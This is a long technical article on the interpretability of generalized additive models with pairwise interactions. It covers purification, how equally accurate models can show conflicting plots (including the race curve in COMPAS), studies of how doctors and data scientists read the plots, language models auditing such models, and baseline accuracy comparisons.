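In other cases, it is impossible to tell from the data whether an interaction exists. If no patient is both male and pregnant, only three of the four combinations of sex and pregnancy contain data, and a constant and two curves can match any three values exactly. Ferrere and colleagues use the simplest terms first when several decompositions fit equally well, so they would report no interaction here. They point out that every GAM-like decomposition of sparse categorical data has the same ambiguity.

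One of their examples is a mushroom dataset whose 22 inputs allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, of which the data contain at most 8,124. Main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly on those rows, but this does not show that the classifier would behave additively on the missing combinations.

Laplace weights give a unique set of plots even when some cells are empty, but they let the model's scores in those cells influence the curves, and no data support those scores. It is therefore worth comparing the curves under empirical and Laplace weights, because the shape of any curve that differs between them depends on combinations of feature values that are rare or absent in the data.

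### Correlation with inputs outside the pair

Purification compares a heat map with the curves for its own two inputs, but a third input can also interfere. Bénard generated data with six normally distributed inputs, each pair having a correlation of 0.5. The target was sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ plus noise, so x₅ and x₆ had no effect on it. An EBM recovered most of the pure terms about as accurately as TreeHFD did, but its plots also included curves for x₅ and x₆. The combined mean square of these two curves was less than 1 per cent of the target's variance, but it fell only from 0.029 with 10,000 rows to 0.025 with 40,000.

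Two-stage fitting can explain this result. While the model contains only curves, x₅ is useful because it is correlated with both x₁ and x₂ and so carries some information about their product. For these inputs, the best additive model gives both x₅ and x₆ the curve 0.074(x² − 1). The combined mean square of the two curves is 0.022, close to what Bénard measured. The program freezes the curves before it fits the products that would have made them unnecessary. Purification can correct the curve for x₅ only if a heat map that includes x₅ happens to offset it.

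*pureGAM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids freezing by fitting curves and pairwise terms together. For numerical inputs, it penalises non-zero row and column means, using smoothed estimates of the data distribution. It encodes categorical inputs so that their terms are pure from the start. pureGAM had a lower RMSE than the EBM on 18 of 23 real datasets. Joint fitting and smoother terms are plausible reasons for this advantage. Purity cannot explain it, because Sun and colleagues prove that the constraint leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged.

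They also show that a weaker constraint does not guarantee a single set of plots. GAMI-Net, a neural version of the GA2M, requires each heat map to be uncorrelated with the model's curves for its two inputs, whereas purity requires it to be uncorrelated with every possible curve for either input. For the product x₁x₂ on a triangular region, GAMI-Net's condition allows one version in which only x₁ has a sloping curve and another in which only x₂ does.

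Even pure maps can mislead. Sun and colleagues used pureGAM to predict how long people take to complete online questionnaires, and simplified one heat map to four cells. The map added time when only the text questions or only the choice questions were long, but subtracted 3.7 minutes when both were. The analysts found this counter-intuitive and attributed it to respondents losing patience.

However, any pure interaction of two inputs with two levels each has this pattern, because each row and column must contain a positive and a negative score to average zero. The map shows only that long questionnaires take less time than the two curves predict, not that they take less time than short ones. Impatience could be the reason, but so could a scale on which the effects aren't additive.

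Zhang and colleagues give another reason not to treat purified plots as the definitive account of the data. If a curve for one input nearly equals a sum of curves for other inputs, a model can use either with almost the same accuracy. Purification selects one set of plots for a given function, but it can't determine which of several nearly equivalent functions the fitting procedure should have found.

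## Do equally accurate models show the same plots?

Purification gives each fitted function a single set of plots, but two programs can fit different functions to the same data and predict equally well. Their plots can then differ in which inputs appear to matter and how those inputs affect the prediction.

### Why many models fit about equally well

Different models can be equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the effect is common in noisy tasks such as predicting who will reoffend.

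Noise can make a wrong model almost as accurate as the correct one. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The target rises by 0.5 for each unit of x₁ and does not depend on x₂, and noise adds a variance of 0.75. A model with the correct slopes, 0.5 and 0, has an RMSE of 0.866. A model that splits the effect equally, with slopes of 0.25 and 0.25, has an RMSE of 0.873, less than 1 per cent higher. If the standard deviation of the noise were a tenth as large, the same split would raise the RMSE by 63 per cent, and the wrong model would be easy to identify.

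*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise makes the set of good models large, and that a large set probably includes some simple ones. This would help explain why additive models often predict well on noisy data. A large set also means that an accurate additive model may have many equally accurate alternatives with different curves.

### Nine ways to fit a GAM

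Chang and colleagues fitted nine kinds of GAM, all without pairwise terms, to ten classification datasets. Six of the datasets are medical, and the other four cover income, credit card fraud, customer departures and reoffending. The datasets range from 457 to 284,807 rows and from 6 to 57 inputs. They repeated each fit on five random splits of the data. The last two columns give the average AUC on test data.

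| Algorithm | How it builds the curves | All ten datasets | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, cycling through the inputs | 0.866 | 0.743 |
| Greedy EBM | Small trees, always on the most useful input | 0.862 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost | Trees with one cut, on the most useful input | 0.866 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost, random inputs | Trees with one cut, on an input picked at random | 0.865 | 0.743 |
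| Spline | Smooth curves | 0.865 | 0.743 |
| FLAM | Steps, with a penalty on every jump | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.853 | 0.727 |
| Logistic regression on bins | A separate coefficient for each bin | 0.852 | 0.735 |
| Logistic regression on bin averages | One coefficient times the average outcome in the bin | 0.835 | 0.722 |

Five algorithms score within 0.002 of one another on average. The greedy EBM scores slightly lower overall but ties for first on COMPAS, where each algorithm's results varied by about 0.015 between splits. Accuracy is therefore no reason to choose one of the top six over another on that dataset.

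### Is there an effect of race?

The COMPAS dataset has six inputs for each of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who reoffends. The curve for race is almost flat in the greedy EBM, but the ordinary EBM shows a clear effect of race, and the spline and FLAM models show a strong one. An auditor could therefore report racial bias or no racial bias depending on the software used.

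The models also differ on length of stay in jail. FLAM shows no effect, while the spline shows risk rising steeply. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because Chang and colleagues found that splines extrapolate over-confidently where there are few cases.

The data, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, are also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) estimates that the organisation's two-year file contains 44.3 per cent more reoffenders than it should. If the same excess applies to the file that Chang and colleagues used, the true rate of reoffending is about 37 per cent instead of 46. In a log-odds model, the extra reoffenders mostly shift the constant, so the curves may be less affected. The race curve has a more serious problem. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that recorded offences are an imperfect proxy for actual offending, so even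 if every algorithm produced the same race curve, it would still describe recorded offences rather than actual ones.

### Greedy and cyclic boosting

The two EBMs differ only in how they choose the next input, and the earlier example shows why that is enough to change their plots. In that example, x₂ is related to the target only through x₁, so it is always slightly less useful than x₁. Greedy boosting therefore picks x₁ at every step and ends with slopes of 0.5 and 0. Cyclic boosting updates each input in turn. With a learning rate of 0.04, it reaches slopes of 0.29 and 0.19 after 50 rounds, when its RMSE is only 0.5 per cent above the best possible. Moving nearly all of the effect to x₁ would take roughly another thousand rounds, and early stopping may well end training before then because the remaining gain is so small.

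If x₁ were the number of previous convictions and x₂ were race, the cyclic model would show an effect of race that disappears once convictions are known. Greedy boosting would be right here, but it can also stop before it reaches a weaker input that has a real effect of its own, and it hides that convictions partly stand in for race. Chang and colleagues prefer the cyclic version for audits because a visible effect prompts people to investigate. That is a good reason to use its curve to flag possible effects, but not to measure them.

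They also measured how widely each model spreads its effects. Starting from the constant alone, they added back one curve at a time, the most useful first, and recorded how quickly the error fell. A score near 0 means that a few curves account for all of the fall in error, and a score near 50 means that all the curves contribute equally. The EBM averaged 20.4 and the greedy EBM 16.2. XGBoost scored 21.7 with random inputs and 18.8 with greedy choice.

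When correlated inputs are about equally useful, the greedy choice between them is close to arbitrary. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) attributes this to fitting trees in sequence, because a tree that uses one input removes part of the signal that later trees could fit. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between random seeds, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2 per cent, because one of the two was clearly more important. These experiments used ordinary boosted trees, but fitting a GAM greedily involves the same choice at each step.

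EBM now takes mostly greedy steps by default, so its curve for race may be flatter than the one from 2021. In *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub, a developer explains that pure cycling tended to overfit some inputs and underfit others, and that this overfitting seems to have caused some of the jaggedness in older plots.

### Losses for small groups

Chang and colleagues argue that greedy models can also be unfair, because an input such as race may matter mainly for small groups. They compared log-loss by race on COMPAS:

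| Group | Defendants | EBM | Greedy EBM | Increase with greedy EBM | Increase if the EBM loses its race input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% | 1.4% |

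For Asian defendants, the greedy model's loss is about 6 per cent higher, and removing race from the ordinary EBM has nearly the same effect. This fits the argument, but 31 people are too few to prove much. The total difference across them is 31 × 0.03 = 0.93 units of log-loss. A single defendant could account for it if the model's probability for that person's actual outcome fell from 50 to 20 per cent. A test set of 15 per cent contains only about five Asian defendants, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. The greedy model did better for the 11 Native American defendants.

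In the census income data, which have larger groups, the greedy model's loss was 5 per cent higher overall and 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". However, removing race from the ordinary EBM raised that group's loss by only 1 per cent, so most of the 19 per cent must have another cause. The two models' AUCs on these data were 0.928 and 0.930, which shows that models with almost the same AUC can still differ clearly in loss.

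### Dips that trees find and splines miss

Some plots disagree because the algorithms can fit different shapes. Chang and colleagues compared models that predict death in intensive care, fitted to 24,508 patients from the MIMIC-II database. One input, the PF ratio, measures how well oxygen passes from the air into a patient's blood. The EBM and FLAM curves both drop sharply at a PF ratio of 332.

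The drop in risk at 332 comes from missing data. Staff usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the mean, so a large low-risk group has a value of exactly 332. The spline could not bend sharply enough to follow the drop. Its curve was too low across the whole range from 300 to 600, so it underestimated the risk of patients whose ratio really was in that range. Its AUC was still 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the EBM, so few people would have noticed the problem from the AUC alone.

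The tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure also dip near 175, 200 and 225, but the spline and FLAM curves do not. Chang and colleagues think doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above a threshold get more aggressive care, which lowers their risk.

### Jumps that trees invent

A second experiment casts doubt on part of that explanation. Chang and colleagues kept the patients' real inputs but replaced the outcomes with ones simulated from a GAM with known curves. When the true curve for blood pressure was a smooth spline, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Treatment can't have caused these in simulated outcomes, so the matching dips in the real data are weak evidence of treatment effects. The drop at 332 is more convincing because it has a documented cause in the data.

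Each algorithm generally did best at recovering curves generated by its own kind of model. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from five kinds of GAM on each of six datasets and scored each algorithm by its worst result. A score of 100 means the algorithm came closest to the true curves, and 0 means it was furthest from them. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and the spline 35. None of them reliably recovers the true curves when the user does not know in advance whether they are smooth or jumpy.

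EBM users can reduce false jumps with more smoothing. InterpretML's demonstration on synthetic data uses 5,000 smoothing rounds instead of the default 500, together with a penalty on small effects. But smoothing may also flatten a real jump like the one at 332.

### Concurvity

Correlation between two inputs is the simplest case of concurvity, which means that a sum of curves for other inputs can imitate a curve for one input:

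h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + h₃(x₃) + …

Suppose a curve h₁ of x₁ nearly equals a sum of curves of the other features. A model can add any multiple of h₁ to its curve for x₁ and subtract the same multiple of those other curves from its curves for the other features, and its predictions hardly change. A table of correlations may not reveal this dependence. If x₁ is normally distributed around zero and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve for x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly.

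Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with simulated data in which the target depends on x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ is nearly the square of x₃. A model with the three correct inputs had an RMSE of 0.528. Replacing x₅ with x₃ raised the RMSE to 0.539, an increase about the size of the variation between random seeds. A reader of the second model would wrongly conclude that the target depends on x₃ rather than x₅.

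Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose a penalty on concurvity for neural additive models, which are GAMs with a small neural network for each curve. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)| over all pairs of inputs

The penalty applies to correlations between the curves' contributions, so it also covers curved relationships such as the V shape. On California house prices, Siems and colleagues trained models from 60 random starting points with and without the penalty. The penalty lowered the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made the importance of each input more consistent between runs. It also kept the contributions of population and number of households small, whereas the models trained without it gave both inputs large contributions that mostly cancelled out.

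The penalty raised RMSE from 0.58 to 0.64, or about 10 per cent. That is a considerable loss of accuracy for a baseline, given that pairwise terms lowered the GAM's error on the same kind of data by 13 per cent in the 2013 GA2M paper. The penalty also doesn't identify the right input. When two inputs were identical, the trained model kept one at random. Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other non-linearly.

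Auditors have a further reason for caution because the penalty could flatten the curve for race in much the same way as greedy boosting, by pushing a model towards using one input from each correlated group. Siems and colleagues leave the consequences for fairness to future work.

### Mapping the set of good models

Instead of picking one model, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe all the good ones at once. Their GAMs are sparse in the sense that training penalises every step in a curve. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is just a list of heights ω, and near the best list ω* the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl:

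L(ω) ≈ L(ω*) + ½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*)

H contains the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how steeply it rises in each direction. The models below a given loss therefore form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is longest in the directions the data constrain least. Zhong and colleagues start from this shape and adjust it to cover as much of the true set of models as possible. In most of their examples, the loss limit is 1 per cent above the lowest loss.

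The ellipsoid makes it quick to find an input's lowest and highest importance among all good models. On a diabetes dataset, glucose stayed important even in the model that relied on it least, so that finding does not depend on which good model is chosen. Users can also request a curve with a different shape. When Zhong and colleagues requested a blood pressure curve that only falls, the program found one in the set in 0.04 seconds. They also requested two curves without the jump at a pressure of 60, but both lay outside the set, and the closest good models kept a small step there.

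They also examined a dip near 330 in the PF ratio. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. The bin at the dip holds only 0.012 per cent of the data, or about three patients if the dataset is the same size as Chang's. Moving the bin's score by 5 on the log-odds scale changes the average loss by at most 5 × 0.00012 = 0.0006, so the data barely constrain the score.

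This seems to contradict the explanation by missing values, which requires a large group at 332. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the bin lies next to 332 and doesn't contain that group. The large group's low risk would then be real, and the neighbouring spike would result only from where the bin boundaries fell.

### What carries over to models with pairs

None of these comparisons included pairwise terms. An EBM with pairs still fits its curves and freezes them before it adds the pairs, so anything that can shift a signal from one curve to another can also do so in a GA2M.

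Heat maps probably add to the disagreement. A map with 64 bins on each side has 4,096 cells, so the 24,508 intensive-care patients would average six per cell, and many cells would be empty. Chang and colleagues measured how much the curves of equally accurate models differ, but the same measurement has yet to be made for the heat maps of GA2Ms.

### Checks a reader can run

The first check is to refit the model on random resamples of the rows and draw all the curves on one plot. A pattern that appears in only some of the refits is not worth explaining. Even a pattern that appears in all of them may come from the algorithm, which is the same in every refit. Zhong and colleagues found that EBMs fitted to resamples were often too similar to one another to outline the set of good models. Like error bars, the variation between refits therefore gives only a lower limit on the uncertainty.

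It is therefore worth fitting a second model alongside an EBM with default settings, such as a spline model or a purely cyclic EBM (with greedy_ratio set to 0). In *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), three neural methods and boosted trees produced matching curves for California house prices wherever data were plentiful, and diverged only in the sparse tails. If two models give different curves for an input, the next step is to remove that input, refit, and see which other inputs' curves change. Those inputs share the removed input's signal, and the reader should interpret them as a group.

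It helps to count the rows behind a jump before interpreting it. InterpretML's `bin_weights_` field stores the total weight of the rows in each bin and heat map cell. Checking it would reveal the three-patient bin, but it can't settle a dispute like the one about race in COMPAS, where both of the largest groups have thousands of members.

Readers can check a jump in a well-populated range with the simulation method used by Chang and colleagues. This involves fitting a smooth model, using its predicted probabilities to draw new outcomes for the same rows, and fitting the EBM to those outcomes. If the jump reappears, the original plot is not evidence that the real risk jumps there.

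## Do people understand these models?

Refitting a model and comparing its plots helps only if somebody can read the plots. People who call a GA2M interpretable may be claiming that software can plot the whole model, that a person can work out its predictions from the plots, or that people make better decisions after seeing them. The first claim is true of every GA2M by construction, but testing the other two requires experiments with people.

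Much research on additive models supports only the claim that the models can be drawn as plots. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(E) Changer or Not?*, compared the plots of five kinds of additive model. They state that by interpretability they mean a model's capacity to produce comprehensible output, not what happens in a reader's mind. The same group and one new co-author then examined the plots of seven kinds of GAM qualitatively and tested the models' accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this work that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Researchers can find out what a program draws by inspecting its plots themselves, but this doesn't tell them whether a doctor or a lender would read the plots correctly. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) notes that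 many papers on GAMs tacitly assume that people can understand any function of one input once it is plotted, and that this assumption is sometimes too strong.

### Doctors reading curves and heat maps

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany. After a ten-minute video, each doctor worked through four curves and four heat maps from a GA2M that predicts deaths in intensive care. Half the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

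The doctors got 91 per cent of the simple reading tasks right, such as finding the score for a given respiratory rate. They also judged 30 yes-or-no statements about the plots, for example that a rate of 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than a rate of 30, and were right 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 83. Specialists scored 89 per cent and residents 78. The median doctor felt "certain" of understanding the plots, but Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding.

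People scored similarly on curves and heat maps. This surprised the researchers, who had often found heat maps harder to interpret when choosing plots for the test. But with roughly 180 answers for each type of plot, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. One of the most common complaints was that the heat maps showed only a weak signal, probably because they shared a scale with the much stronger curves.

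Every question was about a single plot, so the study tested only part of what it takes to predict the model's output. To predict a patient's risk, a doctor would have to add up scores from all 68 plots in the model and convert the total into a probability.

The doctors also decided which of the eight plots they would keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question set no standard for keeping a plot. Some doctors kept odd-looking plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge. Hospitals that want experts to edit a GA2M should therefore agree on a standard first, or the result will depend heavily on who edits the model.

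### Jagged curves take more effort

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) measured how hard people find different curves to read. They recruited 83 people online and excluded the 26 who made any mistake on five questions about ordinary line graphs. The other 57 rated the mental effort of reading curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 curves came from three kinds of GAM and had no labels or context.

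The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula explains 86 per cent of the variance in the curves' average ratings. The first kink adds almost a full point to the predicted effort, and the twelfth adds only about 0.1. In one example, three GAMs produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same input, with predicted efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. A preliminary analysis found that more participants misread values on the curves with higher predicted effort, although effort is not the same as misunderstanding.

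When several models are equally accurate, this is a reason to prefer the one with smoother curves. But a smoother curve can hide something important, such as the drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332 that the spline smoothed over. Kruschel and colleagues did not test heat maps or ask anyone to read several plots together.

### When there are too many plots

At two minutes each, a doctor could go through the pneumonia model's 56 plots in under two hours. Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, which would take about 149 hours at the same pace. They therefore examined its predictions for three patients, showing the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most.

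The top six terms explain only part of such a prediction. The average readmission rate is 8.9 per cent, so a predicted risk of 93 per cent requires the terms to add about 4.95 to the log-odds. For the patient with 40 hospital stays, the top six terms add 1.49, or 30 per cent of that. The rest is the net effect of the other 4,450 terms. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and say that the number relevant to one patient is often below a hundred.

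Reviewing predictions one patient at a time is also a poor way to find dangerous terms. The misleading asthma term in the pneumonia model lowered the predicted risk, so it would never appear in a list of the terms that raise it most. A reviewer would find it only by picking a patient with asthma and also checking the terms that lower the risk.

The alternative is to build a smaller model, but this can reduce accuracy. Hegselmann and colleagues started with a model that had 714 inputs and an AUC of 0.872. Cutting the inputs to 34 lowered the AUC to 0.852, and keeping only 34 of the 561 possible heat maps lowered it only slightly further, to 0.850. The final model was about as accurate as a logistic regression with all 714 inputs, which had an AUC of 0.848.

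Even with only 34 inputs, the model had some that readers could not interpret separately. It had one curve for a patient's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and others for the components of that score. Current software can also produce many plots from an ordinary table. With InterpretML's default settings, 20 inputs give 80 plots for classification and 120 for regression.

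### Do the plots improve decisions?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists examine a model of the census income data. Six used InterpretML's curves, without pairs. Five used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, on a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and added two questions about the model's limits:

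| Problem | Data scientists who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Whether a model fitted to 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Whether 20 misclassified cases show how to improve the model | 8 |

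The data scientists noticed the planted faults on only 11 of 44 opportunities, although the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. The false ages produced a spike at age 38. One user of the GAM plots saw it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

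Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned each person to see GAM plots or SHAP plots. About half of each group saw altered plots, in which the most and least important inputs had swapped names.

Some of the results favour GAMs. People with GAM plots answered more factual questions correctly than people with SHAP plots, and reported less mental effort. Among those who saw altered charts, the GAM group was also more sceptical of the model. The SHAP plots described a different model, so the comparison covers both the models and the plots.

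Only 1.9 per cent of participants could accurately explain the score axis on the plots for single inputs, and 48 per cent did not understand it at all. Many mistook the score for the prediction. Yet about two-thirds rated the model ready for use, and altering the charts did not significantly change that rating.

The survey can't show that the plots caused this confidence, because it had no group without plots. Many participants said they relied on intuition from past projects, and one cited the model's performance figures. But the plots did not prevent overconfidence. People with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the plots more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that better understanding makes people more careful.

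Kaur and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of inputs to a model and whether people could see inside it. People found it easier to predict the output of a model with few inputs, but they were no more willing to follow its advice. Seeing too much detail could lead them to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because the detail overloaded them.

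People who read plots well may not rely on them sensibly either. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave SHAP plots to 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists. The novices answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly and the experts 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The novices tended to let the plots guide their analysis, which risked over-reliance, while the experts used them selectively to check their own hypotheses.

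The pneumonia model remains the best argument that transparency helps, because researchers reading its plots found suspicious terms that an earlier project had missed. However, they specialised in such models and already knew about the asthma problem, so they were looking for similar ones. Their success shows what careful experts can find, but Kaur's participants are probably more like the software's everyday users.

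### Language models as readers of the plots

Language models could help with models that have too many plots for people to check. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted the curves of GAMs into text and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. The full pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, but each term fitted easily.

GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of the 12 curves that only rise or only fall, but wrongly put 9 of 50 others in the same category, most of which nearly fit it. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones.

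A language model might draw on its training data about a subject instead of describing the curve. To check this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that the altered model predicted higher survival for men, and described this as counterintuitive. In the pneumonia model, GPT-4 flagged a fall in risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and suggested that there were few such patients or that they had received more aggressive care. A clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful, but the rating reflects only one person's opinion of one curve.

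A much larger test appeared in November 2026. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a false step in risk or made the predictions too low for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times. It saw no plots and could only request predictions for inputs of its choice, so this tests a language model's ability to audit a model rather than to read curves. It also wrote a formula to imitate each model:

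| Kind of model | Variance in the model's output that the formula reproduced | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.5% | 1.5 |
| EBM | 99.0% | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.7% | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 94.1% | 4.1 |

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including every run on an EBM. But the flaws were large, and the instructions listed the kinds of problem to look for. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

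False alarms were common. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 per cent of those failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real steps in the model that were too small to pass, but 15 per cent of all the checked reports described something they could not find in the model. EBMs drew the most reports because their curves consist of steps, and a reviewer would have had over twenty items to sort through per run. But the planted flaw was first on the list in nearly every run that found it.

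GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable at finding new medical knowledge. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models. Only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of relationships between randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Keeping only relationships that also appeared in the training data raised the language model's rate to 33 per cent, close to the 30 per cent for a standard regression search. Excluding duplicates, 19 of the language model's relationships passed both checks, and the regression search had already found 16 of them.

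## How is a baseline comparison made, and what does a gap show?

To see how much accuracy a GA2M gives up compared with a black box, an analyst can fit a linear model, a GAM, a GA2M and a black box to the same data. Each model can represent more complex patterns than the one before, so any drop in test error from one to the next suggests which kinds of patterns the data contain.

| Step | What the new model adds | What a fall in error suggests |
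|---|---|---|
| Linear model to GAM | Curves instead of straight lines | Single inputs have curved effects |
| GAM to GA2M | Surfaces for pairs of inputs | Pairs of inputs interact |
| GA2M to black box | Everything else | Three or more inputs interact, or the black box fits better for another reason |

### The ladder in 2013

Lou and colleagues built this ladder for ten datasets when they introduced the GA2M, with a random forest as the black box. They trained all the models on 80 per cent of the rows and tested them on the rest. The first five datasets below are regression tasks, with errors in RMSE, and the other five are classification tasks, with error rates in per cent.

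| Dataset | Linear | GAM | GA2M | Forest | Pairs in the GA2M | Share of the gap that pairs close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 10 | 50% |
| CompAct | 7.92 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 | 210 | 72% |
| Pole | 30.41 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 | 1,000 | 108% |
| California houses | 7.28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 28 | 88% |
| MSLR10k | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1,000 | 50% |
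| Spambase | 6.22 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 1,000 | 94% |
| Gisette | 15.78 | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 1,000 | 149% |
| Magic | 17.11 | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 | 45 | 40% |
| Letter | 27.54 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 | 120 | 79% |
| Physics | 30.02 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 | 1,000 | 180% |

The last column divides the fall in error from the GAM to the GA2M by the fall from the GAM to the forest. For Letter, this is

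(17.84 − 8.62) / (17.84 − 6.16) = 9.22 / 11.68 = 79%

How much curves and pairs each help differs between datasets. On CompAct, which describes the state of multi-user computers, curves alone achieve 95 per cent of the forest's improvement over linear regression. On Pole, a telecommunications problem, pairs reduce the error by more than curves do. On Magic, pairs close only 40 per cent of the gap.

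Averaging the results hides these differences. Over the five classification datasets, the GA2M's error is on average 19 per cent below the GAM's, and the forest's is 21 per cent below. From these figures, anyone working with data like Magic would wrongly conclude that the GA2M and the forest are interchangeable.

The shares in the last column mean little where the gap itself is small. On Spambase, the GAM and the forest differ by 0.33 percentage points, about half the variation in either model's results between repeated runs. For regression, squared errors are also slightly better for calculating the shares, because noise in the target adds the same amount to every model's mean squared error and so cancels when one is subtracted from another. This makes little difference for California houses, where the share becomes 89 per cent instead of 88.

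The GA2M had a lower error than the forest on Pole, Gisette and Physics, but each of those three GA2Ms contained 1,000 heat maps. The results are evidence that a model can do without interactions of three or more inputs, but they don't show that a model somebody could read would have been as accurate. A more useful comparison also includes a GA2M with only as many plots as its users are prepared to look at. Limiting the plots can reduce performance, and it lowered the AUC of Hegselmann and colleagues' intensive-care model by 0.022.

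### What else can cause a gap

A random forest can approximate any function that a GA2M can express, so the forest's higher error on Pole, Gisette and Physics must come from how it fits the data, or from chance. The GA2M uses boosting, while the forest averages independent trees, so the two models in the 2013 comparison differ in fitting method as well as in the functions they can express. The difference in fitting method could account for part of the forest's lead on Magic and Letter.

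Using gradient boosting throughout avoids this problem. Trees with a single cut produce a GAM, trees at most two cuts deep add pairwise interactions, and deeper trees produce a black box. Only the number of inputs that can interact changes from one model to the next.

The GA2M's settings can also create a gap. If the model has too few pairs, adding more should shrink the gap. Too few pairs cannot explain the gap on the Magic dataset, where the GA2M included all 45 pairs. Coarse bins blur any effect that changes quickly, and InterpretML's default of 64 bins per input for pairs may be too few to map house prices by latitude and longitude. Refitting with more bins takes a few minutes and shows whether coarse bins caused the gap.

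The gap between a GAM and a GA2M can also understate an interaction. When two inputs are strongly correlated, the GAM's curves can absorb most of their interaction, so the GA2M may barely improve on the GAM even if the formula behind the data is a pure product of the two inputs.

### Equal treatment

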